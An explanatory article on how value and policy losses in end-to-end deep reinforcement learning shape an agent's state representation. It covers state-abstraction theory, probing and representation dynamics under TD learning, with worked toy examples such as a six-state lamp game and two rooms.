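# How reward shapes state representations in end-to-end deep reinforcement learning

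## What is a state representation, and how does reward come to shape it?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game or steers a robot arm. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for this, so the agent can start from raw input such as the pixels on a screen. Between this input and the choice of action, the network computes a list of numbers that summarises the current situation, called the agent's state representation.

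In the most common set-up, the training signal that improves the agent's behaviour also determines what goes into the representation, so nobody specifies this by hand. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera picks up both the colour of the buildings and the speed of the other vehicles, although only the speed matters for driving. It is not obvious what happens to the colour in the learned representation.

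### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and reward, without the earlier history. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

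The agent's aim is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the distant ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The value function $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the average return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ is the same average with the first action fixed at $a$. An agent with the Q-function of the best possible policy can act perfectly by always picking the action with the highest Q.

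*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a column of five cells. The game stops at either end, and the only reward is 1 for entering the bottom cell, the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cell next to the goal has an optimal value of 1, the cell above it 0.9, and the one above that 0.81, so moving down is always best. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step before the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up and moving down from the middle cell have the same optimal value, since the agent can go up first and still reach the goal later for the same return.

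Now suppose that each cell also had a painted wall, red or blue at random in each game. None of these values would change.

### The encoder and the heads

An agent usually receives an observation $o$, such as one video frame, rather than the state itself. A single frame may leave out something important, like the direction a ball is moving. Common remedies are to feed in the last few frames together or to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

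The encoder $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns the observation (or the history of observations) into a vector of features, $z = \phi(o)$, called the representation. The heads are small networks that take $z$ as input and each produce one kind of output. A value head outputs a single number, the estimate of $V$, and a policy head outputs a probability for each action. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from pixels, has no policy head. It outputs one Q-value per action, and the action with the largest value is chosen.

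The heads never receive the observation, only $z$. If the encoder gives two situations identical features, no head can tell them apart.

Actor-critic agents have both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The two can share one encoder or each have their own. With a shared encoder, value errors and policy errors both change the same features. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compare the two designs in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*.

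### From a reward back to the encoder's weights

Take one training step in the column of cells. The agent stands next to the goal, moves down, receives a reward of 1, and the game ends. Suppose the value head had predicted 0.2. The prediction error, which the field calls the temporal-difference or TD error, is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 1 + 0 - 0.2 = 0.8.$$

Training then moves each weight $w$ in the direction that would have raised the prediction, in proportion to the error: $w \leftarrow w + \eta\, \delta\, \nabla_w V(s)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The head's own weights change first. But the prediction also depended on the features, and the features depended on the encoder's weights. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied layer by layer from output to input, therefore carries the error further down:

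$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_{\text{encoder}}} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial z} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial w_{\text{encoder}}}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose the representation has two features, $z_1 = 0.4$ and $z_2 = 0.7$, and the value head is a weighted sum with weights 0.5 and 0. The prediction is then $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0 \times 0.7 = 0.2$, as above. The signal that reaches $z_1$ is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the encoder's weights shift to make $z_1$ larger for this observation. The signal that reaches $z_2$ is $0.8 \times 0 = 0$.

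Suppose $z_2$ records the colour of the wall, 0.7 for red and −0.7 for blue. The reward in this example puts no pressure on the encoder to sharpen or erase this feature. The head's weight on $z_2$ moves a little, but over many games with random colours these changes tend to cancel out. The colour feature then stays roughly as it was, unless changes made to improve $z_1$ disturb it, which can happen because both features share the encoder's earlier layers.

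This works even if some steps give no reward. One cell further up, $r$ is 0 but $\gamma V(s')$ is not, so the value of the goal spreads backwards through the predictions. The target $r + \gamma V(s')$ contains an output of the network, which the update treats as a fixed number. This is a stop-gradient, an operation that lets a number pass forward but blocks the training signal from passing back. As a further precaution, DQN computes its targets with an old copy of the weights, which it refreshes only at intervals (François-Lavet, Henderson et al., 2018, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

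The policy head has a loss of its own. It uses the advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the value head had predicted, and it makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Murphy writes the combined loss for a shared network as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \big(V(s_t) - y_t\big)^2 - \lambda_2\, A_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda_3\, \mathbb{H}(\pi),$$

averaged over time steps. Here $y_t$ is the target for the value, the $\lambda$s are fixed weights, and the last term rewards a spread-out policy so that the agent keeps exploring.

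In end-to-end training, the gradients of the reinforcement learning loss adjust every layer, from the one that receives the pixels to the last one before the action. According to Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, this has been standard practice since the Atari results. The alternatives start from a pretrained encoder. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares end-to-end training with two of them, one that freezes the encoder and one that lets reward adjust it at a tenth of the normal learning rate.

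### A minimum, with no maximum

A value or policy loss sets a minimum amount of information that the encoder must keep. If two situations have different values and the encoder gives them the same features, some error remains however long training runs. The theory of state abstraction covers exactly which differences the encoder must keep. But the loss has no term that penalises keeping more, so it is too strong to say, as people often do, that an agent trained on reward throws away whatever is irrelevant to reward. Whether this extra information survives depends on the network's capacity, the training procedure and the data.

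In information theory, a representation $z$ of an input $x$ is sufficient for a target $y$ if $x$ adds nothing about $y$ once $z$ is known. This means $I(x; y \mid z) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation, so discarding any more information would make it insufficient. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) uses these definitions and notes that the raw input is always sufficient, and that networks with many spare parameters and no regularisation may never reach a minimal representation. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) makes a similar point with a "copycat" network, which passes its inputs along unchanged and can perform equally well.

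Anyone who wants minimality has to ask for it. The information bottleneck, a training objective that *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) sets out, does so with a second term:

$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\, I(x; z).$$

The first term keeps $z$ useful for the task, and the second penalizes the information $z$ carries about the input. Ordinary value and policy losses have a counterpart to the first term but not the second.

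An example by Garcin and colleagues shows how little information an optimal policy can need. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Its observations contain the specifications, all the parts on the line, and the part now up for inspection. To act perfectly, the policy needs only two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject", so the encoder can discard the shapes and the number of parts. But Garcin and colleagues arrive at this two-code encoder only because their definition of an optimal representation requires maximal compression as well as the lowest possible loss. An encoder that kept every shape would achieve the same loss.

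Some of the cleanest evidence of what networks do comes from image classifiers. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on synthetic pictures in which they controlled shape, texture and colour separately. In another dataset, each picture showed a large letter made up of small letters. A simple readout from an upper layer of an untrained network could identify both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing. Training on one feature made that feature easier to read out and the irrelevant one harder, but the irrelevant one stayed above chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to read out than in the untrained network. An agent's training signal is much noisier than the correct labels these classifiers received, so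 the percentages should not carry over to agents, but the partial loss of information probably does.

Deep networks do not always go through a long phase of compressing the input away after fitting their task, although an older, stronger thesis held that they do. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how this compression appeared in networks with tanh activation functions but not in those with ReLU, which generalised well anyway.

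Near-total loss of information does occur, though. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes a system that adapts its behaviour at ambiguous doors by encoding the outcomes of its earlier attempts. Unless it was also trained to reconstruct those outcomes, the encoder gave them all almost identical vectors. The system still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the raw baseline, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

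### Present, readable, used

An agent can "represent" a variable in three different senses. The variable is present if the features carry any information about it, however hard that information is to extract. It is readable if a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained on the frozen representation, can recover it. It is used if the agent's behaviour depends on it.

A representation can contain all the information needed to determine a variable even when a linear probe cannot recover it. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 at random, and a variable is 1 exactly when they differ. The features determine the variable completely, but a linear probe does no better than guessing. A more powerful probe would find it, but powerful probes can also memorise arbitrary labels, so careful researchers retrain the probe on shuffled labels to check how much of its accuracy comes from the probe rather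 than the representation.

There is a wider gap between what a probe can read from a representation and what the policy uses. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. A linear probe on an early layer recovered how much of the task remained with $R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect. When they changed the instruction to ask for an apple instead of a pear, the probe's output barely moved, so it apparently depended on the images alone. They then pushed the layer's activations along the probe's direction, as if the task were 20% further along. The change did not appear in later layers, and the actions did not shift to match. This shows that the signal the probe found could not be used to steer behaviour, though the policy may still compute progress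 in another way.

A network can also use information that a probe does not read well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects and finds activations in the middle layers that influence the answer, although a probe reads the count from them only weakly. In the last layer, a probe reads the count clearly from the same kind of activation, but the activation does not influence the answer. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) finds that hidden states in agents built on language models carry the relative value of the available actions, but that this value does not determine which action the agent picks.

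A successful probe is evidence that a variable is present in the representation, and a failed probe is weak evidence that it is absent. Neither result shows whether the network uses the variable. Testing that requires an intervention, such as deleting the direction that the probe found and measuring how performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues.

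### Other losses, and two kinds of change

The encoder can also get gradients from an auxiliary loss, which is an extra training loss besides the value and policy losses. Many auxiliary losses are self-supervised: their targets come from the agent's own experience, such as the next observation, and need no reward or labels. Stooke and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on reward alone. Features are hard to learn when reward is rare, and features learned from one reward may be of little use for another task. With a stop-gradient between the encoder and the heads, the auxiliary loss alone shapes the encoder, and reward trains only the heads.

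The information an encoder has dropped begins to matter when the environment or the objective changes. In an environment shift, the observations, layouts or dynamics change while the intended objective stays the same. For example, the assembly line gets new lighting or unfamiliar parts, but the job is still to reject the defective ones. In an objective change, the environment stays the same and the reward changes. For example, the factory now wants the red parts separated from the blue ones. An encoder with only the codes "accept" and "reject" gives a sound red part and a sound blue part the same features, so retraining the heads cannot separate them. If the encoder happened to keep colour, a new head may be enough.

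## Which differences between states must a value or policy loss preserve?

An encoder can safely ignore the colour of a wall that has no effect on reward. Whether it must preserve other differences between states depends on the loss that trains it. For example, two states may require the same action but have different values, or have the same value but lead to different futures.

State abstraction theory classifies these cases. A state abstraction is a rule that treats some different states as the same, and an encoder applies such a rule whenever it gives two states identical features. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders the main kinds of abstraction for Markov decision processes (MDPs) from finest to coarsest. Abstraction A is at least as fine as abstraction B if B merges every pair of states that A merges.

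### Six states and a lamp

In an invented game, the agent stands at location A, B or C and a lamp is either on or off, so there are six states. The agent has two actions, Go and Press, and the discount factor is 0.9. Press flips the lamp, gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. Go never changes whether the lamp is on.

| Location | What Go does | $Q^*$ of Go | $Q^*$ of Press |
|---|---|---|---|
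| A | pays 0.9 and ends the game | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | pays 0 and leads to C | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| C | pays 1 and ends the game | 1 | 0.9 |

Here $Q^*$ is the Q-function of the best possible policy. From B, Go gives no immediate reward and takes the agent to C, which has value 1, so the value of Go is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In any location, Press takes one step without moving the agent, so its value is 0.9 times the value of that location. None of these values depends on the lamp.

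### From six classes to one

Each definition below restricts which states may share features, but none requires any states to share them. An encoder that gives all six states different features therefore satisfies every definition, so the counts are for the coarsest encoder each definition allows.

The finest useful abstraction is the observation-predictive one. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, place it above the kinds that Li and colleagues defined. It allows a merger only if both states give the same expected reward and the same distribution over next observations $o'$:

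$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[r\mid s_1,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s_2,a]\ \text{ and }\ P(o'\mid s_1,a)=P(o'\mid s_2,a)\quad\text{for all } a, o'.$$

The matching losses are reward prediction and observation prediction. In the game, pressing with the lamp on produces a picture with the lamp off, and pressing with it off produces a picture with it on. The encoder must therefore preserve whether the lamp is on as well as the location, which gives six classes of states.

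An encoder can keep less information to predict the next observation than to reconstruct the current one. Suppose the screen also shows fresh random static at every step. The static at one step does not help predict the static at the next, so the encoder can drop it and still predict as well as possible. A reconstruction loss would force the encoder to keep it. Ni and colleagues show that an encoder from which the full state can be reconstructed satisfies every other definition on the ladder, but this holds only if a single observation reveals the whole state.

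The next kind is model-irrelevance, also known as bisimulation. It replaces the next observation with the next representation, $z'=\phi(s')$:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[r\mid s_1,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s_2,a]\ \text{ and }\ P(z'\mid s_1,a)=P(z'\mid s_2,a)\quad\text{for all } a, z'.$$

Dean and Givan brought this idea to planning in 1997, in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, with an algorithm that finds the coarsest grouping in which all states of a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. The corresponding losses for a neural network are reward prediction and self-prediction. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write out the version that an agent called DeepMDP uses:

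$$J_{\text{reward}}=\big(\hat R(\phi(s),a)-r\big)^2,\qquad J_{\text{self}}=-\log \hat P\big(\bar\phi(s')\mid \phi(s),a\big).$$

$\hat R$ and $\hat P$ are small networks on top of the representation, and the bar marks a stop-gradient.

Self-prediction combined with reward prediction lets the encoder drop the lamp, just as a pure value loss does, even though it sounds like a loss about how the world works. The lamp's current setting helps to predict only its next setting, and once the encoder leaves the lamp out, the next setting is no longer part of the target. The encoder must still distinguish A, B and C, because Go gives rewards of 0.9, 0 and 1 in them, respectively, so the six states become three classes.

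Self-prediction can drop features the agent controls as well as those it cannot influence. Luo and colleagues study environments in which the latent state splits into a task-relevant part and noise that evolves on its own and does not affect the reward. An encoder that keeps only the task-relevant part satisfies both conditions. The agent has full control over the lamp, but this abstraction can still leave it out because the lamp never affects reward or anything that leads to reward.

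$Q^*$-irrelevance is coarser again. It asks only for equal optimal Q-values:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;Q^*(s_1,a)=Q^*(s_2,a)\quad\text{for all } a.$$

A value loss imposes this requirement if training succeeds and the Q-head outputs $Q^*$ exactly. A and B have the same pair of values, (0.9, 0.81), so they may now share features. C has (1, 0.9) and must have different features, which leaves two classes.

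A planner that works with these two classes has an incorrect model of the game. If it gives A and B equal weight, then in its model Go from the merged class gives a reward of 0.45 and leads to C half of the time, which is true of neither location. The value is still correct, because $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$, and any other weighting of A and B also gives 0.9. In work on world models, getting correct values from an incorrect model is called value equivalence.

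At the coarse end is $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which keeps only the optimal action:

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*(s_1)=\pi^*(s_2).$$

This is the only requirement for an encoder trained solely through a policy head. Go is the best action in all six states of the game, so the encoder can collapse them into one class. The assembly-line agent's "accept" and "reject" codes are an abstraction of this kind.

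In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone introduced the idea of grouping states by their optimal action. Their example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Until the passenger is in the taxi, the destination doesn't affect the best action. A policy can therefore ignore it until then, but a value function must account for it throughout, because a distant destination delays the final reward and so lowers the value from the start of the trip.

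### Why the order holds

Li and colleagues defined their abstractions for fully observed states. Ni and colleagues extend the order to histories, for agents that see only part of the environment at a time, and prove that

$$\phi_{\text{observation}}\succeq\phi_{\text{model}}\succeq\phi_{Q^*}\succeq\phi_{\pi^*},$$

where $\succeq$ means "at least as fine as". Any encoder that satisfies one definition also satisfies those to its right, but the reverse can fail.

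Suppose the encoder updates its representation from the old representation, the action and the new observation, as a recurrent network does. If the representation predicts the next observation, it also predicts the next representation. If it predicts both the reward and the next representation, an agent can chain these predictions, add up the discounted rewards and get the correct Q-values. The optimal action is the one with the highest Q-value.

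The recurrent update matters when the agent only partially observes the state. Ni and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which a representation predicts the next observation correctly but not the one after it. By contrast, they prove that one-step self-prediction implies self-prediction over any number of steps.

They also prove a less obvious result, which is that self-prediction plus a correct $Q^*$ implies reward prediction. If the Q-head is exact, the reward is whatever remains of the Q-value after subtracting the discounted value of the next state. Self-prediction makes this next value computable from the representation, so the reward is computable too:

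$$R_z(z,a)=Q(z,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim P_z(\cdot\mid z,a)}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big].$$

In the game, an encoder trained on values alone may merge A and B. Adding self-prediction rules this out, because Go ends the game from A but leads to C from B. This requires counting the end of the game as a next state, so an implementation that skips final steps would not push the encoder to separate A and B. With A and B separate, the formula recovers the rewards of Go: $0.9 - 0.9 \times 0 = 0.9$ at A and $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$ at B. The encoder has then learned the three classes of model-irrelevance without a reward head.

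In real training neither condition holds exactly, and Ni and colleagues give a version with errors. If the Q-values are off by at most $\alpha$ and the predicted distribution of next representations is off by at most $\delta$, the recovered reward is off by at most

$$\alpha+\gamma(\alpha+\rho\,\delta),$$

where $\rho$ measures how steeply the value can change across the representation space. An agent whose values jump between nearby representations therefore gets a weak guarantee even if its self-prediction is good.

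A self-prediction loss alone does not force the encoder to preserve any differences between states. If the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every state, the predictor can achieve zero loss by always outputting $c$, even though the representation contains no information about the state. Observation prediction avoids this problem because its targets come from outside the network. Self-prediction needs an additional loss that rules out the constant solution, such as a reward or value loss. The stop-gradients in practical versions also help prevent collapse to this solution during training.

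### Where known algorithms stand

Ni and colleagues use these results to place existing algorithms on the ladder by what each one trains its encoder to do. Some of these placements are listed below.

| What shapes the encoder | Abstraction | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| values only | $Q^*$-irrelevance | model-free agents, with or without recurrent memory |
| values and rewards | unknown | MuZero |
| values and self-prediction | model-irrelevance | SPR, PBL |
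| values, rewards and self-prediction | model-irrelevance | DeepMDP, EfficientZero, TD-MPC |
| rewards and self-prediction | model-irrelevance | TCRL |
| values and observation prediction | observation-predictive | OFENet |
| rewards, self-prediction and reconstruction | observation-predictive | belief-based agents |

Model-free agents learn values or policies directly, without a model of the environment. Ni and colleagues group classic model-based agents with them, even though these agents learn a model and train their policies on experience simulated with it. The value network in such an agent usually has its own encoder, which the model's losses don't train. So even if the agent's world model is accurate, its value function's features need not distinguish more states than $Q^*$ requires.

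MuZero, DeepMind's planning agent for board games and Atari, is classed as "unknown" because it predicts rewards and values but has no loss that compares its predicted next representation with the encoded one. It must make more distinctions than $Q^*$ alone requires, but nothing guarantees model-irrelevance.

The table describes encoders whose losses have reached the optimum. A trained network may preserve more or fewer differences between states than its row lists.

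### Which abstractions are safe for planning and learning

The coarsest abstraction allows a perfect policy but can prevent an agent from finding it. For example, the game could have another location, D, where Press operates a lift to C with a reward of 0 and Go leads to A with a reward of 0.05. The true values at D are $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ for Press and $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.86$ for Go, so the agent should choose Press.

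Grouping states by optimal action leaves two classes, D and everything else. A planner that uses only these classes assigns A, B and C a single value $V$. At D it compares $0.9V$ for Press with $0.05 + 0.9V$ for Go, so it chooses Go whatever $V$ is. The representation can express the optimal policy, "press at D, go elsewhere", but the planner fails because it has to compare C with A and its features no longer distinguish them. Jong and Stone saw the same danger in their own method and warned that plain merging disrupts the meaning of the value function.

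In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman list the abstractions that avoid this. One is $a^*$-irrelevance, another of the five kinds from Li and colleagues, which merges states only if they share both the optimal action and its value. Planning with model-irrelevance, $Q^*$-irrelevance or $a^*$-irrelevance always yields a policy that is optimal in the original problem, but planning with $\pi^*$-irrelevance may not.

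The results are similar for Q-learning, which updates Q-values from experience instead of planning. With model-irrelevance or $Q^*$-irrelevance, it converges to an optimal policy. With $a^*$-irrelevance, the values may never converge unless the agent gathers its experience with a fixed policy, though the action with the highest value is optimal either way. With $\pi^*$-irrelevance, Q-learning can converge to a bad policy, but Walsh and colleagues add that policy search may still work there. This fits the example, since a method that tries both actions at D and compares their actual returns would get 0.9 for one and 0.86 for the other.

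Walsh and colleagues mainly want to transfer an abstraction from solved problems to new ones. Their procedure solves a set of source problems and keeps every state variable that the chosen abstraction depends on in at least one of them. The agent then plans or learns in the new problem using only those variables. With enough source problems, the guarantees above also hold in the new problem. They warn that the selected variables may not be sufficient if there are few source problems or the new problem is unusual.

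They demonstrate this on a grid world with four variables: the position X and Y, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter can each take $d$ values. Besides moving, the agent can advance the Counter at a cost of 1, or advance the Color at a cost of 1 plus the current Color. The three abstractions they test keep different variables:

| Abstraction | Variables kept | Number of abstract states | Planning result |
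|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Color, Y, X | grows with $d$ | optimal |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | Y, X | constant | optimal |
| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | X | constant | suboptimal |

Without abstraction, the number of states grows with $d^2$. All three drop the Counter. The best action in the source problem depends only on X, but planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the new problems, as in the game with the lift.

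The Color changes neither the best action nor that action's value, but it changes the penalty for advancing the Color, and so the Q-value of an action that an optimal agent would not take. A network like DQN, with one Q-value output per action, therefore has to represent the Color to estimate that Q-value correctly, while an actor-critic agent whose critic estimates only $V$ does not. If the actor-critic agent's policy and value heads share an encoder and both are exact, states that the encoder merges must have the same optimal action and the same $V^*$, which is exactly $a^*$-irrelevance. If the actor has its own encoder, that encoder needs only $\pi^*$-irrelevance. The choice of heads, and of which ones share an encoder, therefore affects which differences the loss preserves.

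### Nearly equal values

These definitions are all-or-nothing, but real losses depend on the size of the error. Suppose an encoder merges C with A and B, and half of the training data comes from C. The best single prediction for Go is then 0.95, which is off by 0.05 in all three states, giving a squared error of 0.0025. The loss favours an encoder that keeps C separate, but only slightly.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much such near-misses can cost. If an abstraction merges states only when their optimal Q-values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action, then a policy planned on the merged states loses at most

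$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in value from any starting state. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the loss is zero, which agrees with Li and colleagues. The bound grows quickly, though. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it equals $200\varepsilon$, while no policy can be worth more than 10. The guarantee therefore says nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05. Merging C with A and B means $\varepsilon = 0.1$, well past that point. Yet the merger costs nothing in the original game and 0.04 at D in the game with the lift. Small errors in value can be harmless or harmful depending on whether some decision turns on them, and the size of the error alone does not settle which.

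### Mirror images

The abstractions so far compare the same action in both states, so they miss similarities that are obvious to a person, such as two positions that mirror each other. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate this with a two-by-two grid that has a reward in one corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through that corner swaps the two cells next to the goal. The agent reaches the goal by moving right from one of these cells and up from the other. Bisimulation cannot merge them because "right" has different results in the two cells.

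An MDP homomorphism can, because it relabels the actions along with the states. In the symmetric case, it uses a map $g_s$ on states and a map $g_a$ on actions that leave the transitions and rewards unchanged:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(g_s(s')\mid g_s(s),g_a(a)\big),\qquad r(s,a)=r\big(g_s(s),g_a(a)\big).$$

In the grid, the state map swaps the two coordinates, and the action map swaps up with right and down with left. Two of the four cells merge, leaving three abstract states. The merged state has an action "move to the goal", which means "right" in one cell and "up" in the other.

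An encoder cannot simply merge the two cells in this way. If it gave them identical features, a policy head could not choose right in one and up in the other, and a head with one Q-value per action would be wrong in at least one of them. A head that outputs only $V$ could be correct in both, since they are equally far from the goal. A network can still give mirrored states similar features that differ enough to choose the right action, and Halvagal and colleagues test which algorithms lead to this.

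### A requirement that moves during training

All the Q-values above are for an optimal policy. During training, a critic estimates the values of the agent's current policy, which can require other distinctions. Suppose the agent in the original game still picks Go and Press with equal probability. Then C is worth $V(C) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9\,V(C)$, or about 0.91. Go from B is worth only about 0.82, while Go from A is still worth 0.9, so the critic has to distinguish A from B. As the agent learns to choose Go every time, the value of C rises to 1, the gap closes, and the loss no longer requires the encoder to distinguish the two states.

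Even the lamp can become relevant in this way. Suppose a policy chooses Go when the lamp is on and Press when it is off. Location C is then worth 1 with the lamp on but 0.9 with it off, because the agent spends a step switching it on first. In the original ladder, the level just below model-irrelevance is $Q^\pi$-irrelevance, which requires merged states to have equal Q-values under every policy. But model-irrelevance drops the lamp, and the values under this policy depend on it. Model-irrelevance therefore need not imply $Q^\pi$-irrelevance when a policy acts differently in states that the abstraction merges. If the actor and the critic share an encoder that omits the lamp, no such policy can arise. If they have separate encoders, an actor that reacts to the lamp makes it relevant to the critic as well.

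## How does training decide which features the encoder keeps?

The abstractions above describe an encoder after successful training. They do not determine whether training will succeed or what happens to features that the loss does not require, such as the lamp. Both depend on the gradients the encoder receives during training.

### What one update does to the features

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse a simple model in which an encoder and a value head learn together. The value of a state is a weighted sum of its features, $V(s)=\phi(s)^\top w$. With the features of all states stacked as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, this becomes

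$$V=\Phi w.$$

The agent follows a fixed policy, with expected rewards $R$ and a transition matrix $P$ that holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The expected TD errors form a vector with one entry per state:

$$\delta = R+\gamma P\Phi w-\Phi w.$$

The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Its target $y=R+\gamma P\Phi w$ sits behind a stop-gradient, so only the prediction counts when differentiating with respect to one state's features:

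$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \phi(s)}\,\tfrac12\big(y(s)-\phi(s)^\top w\big)^2=-\delta(s)\,w.$$

Gradient descent with step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore makes the changes

$$\Delta\Phi=\alpha\,\delta\,w^\top,\qquad \Delta w=\beta\,\Phi^\top\delta.$$

The TD error determines how far each state's features move, and $w$ determines the direction, which is the same for every state. A feature whose weight is zero, like the wall colour in the column of cells, does not move.

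The model lets each state's features change independently, so it leaves out the disturbance that shared encoder weights can cause in a real network.

### Two rooms

In an invented example, an agent moves between two rooms. At each step it changes rooms with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays where it is. Each step that starts in the left room gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Feature 1 has the same value in both rooms, feature 2 has a different value in each, and the head starts with weights $w=(1,0)$.

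| Room | Features | $V$ | Target | TD error | Features after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | (1.09, 1) |
| Right | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | (0.99, −1) |

With both step sizes at 0.1, the encoder starts to separate the rooms along feature 1, even though feature 2 already separates them perfectly. Feature 2 does not change on this step, but its weight rises from 0 to $0.1\times(0.9\times1+(-0.1)\times(-1))=0.10$ because the errors correlate with it. On the next step feature 2 changes too, by about 0.008 in the left room. So a feature that helps to predict value can gain a weight first and receive a gradient afterwards.

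Without the reward, both TD errors are −0.1, so they no longer correlate with feature 2, and its weight stays at 0. The weight on feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.98. If training continues in small steps, this weight goes to 0 and feature 1 levels off at about 0.71. The prediction is then correct, and the encoder receives no further gradient. Lyle and Rowland warn that sparse reward can stop feature learning in this way. Feature 2 does not change, but a useful feature that did not exist at the start would not form.

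The outcome depends on the feature's starting value. If feature 1 begins at 0.5 instead of 1, it goes to zero and the weight levels off at 0.71. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) describes how a reward-prediction loss can likewise push features towards zero when reward is sparse, in deep agents that learn features and reward weights together.

In the two-room model, a reward that arrives later restarts learning in either case. A deep network may not recover so easily. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) points out that a network with zero weights in its last layer adapts to new targets much more easily than one whose ReLU units are stuck at zero. A ReLU unit with a negative input outputs zero and passes no gradient back.

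### What temporal-difference learning picks up without reward

Temporal-difference learning can capture how states connect even without reward. Lyle and Rowland show this first for a table of values with no encoder. Suppose the initial estimates for the two rooms are 3 and 1, although the true values are both 0.

TD learning pulls each estimate towards the discounted average of the estimates one step later. The agent moves between the rooms, so this averaging draws the two estimates together, to 1.28 and 1.15 after five units of training time. Monte Carlo learning instead pulls each estimate towards the return the agent collected, which is 0. After the same time the estimates have shrunk to 0.020 and 0.007, but they are still in the ratio 3 to 1 and never reflect the connection between the rooms.

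Eigenvectors explain the difference. An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values over the states that averaging over the next step only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. In the two rooms, the pattern (1, 1) has $\lambda=1$ and the pattern (1, −1) has $\lambda=0.5$. If $U_i$ are the eigenvectors and $c_i$ their shares in the initial error, TD learning gives

$$V_t-V^\pi=\sum_i c_i\,e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\,U_i.$$

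The first pattern decays at rate 0.1 and the second at 0.55, so the first soon makes up most of the error. Monte Carlo learning shrinks every pattern at the same rate, so its estimates move in a straight line to the correct values.

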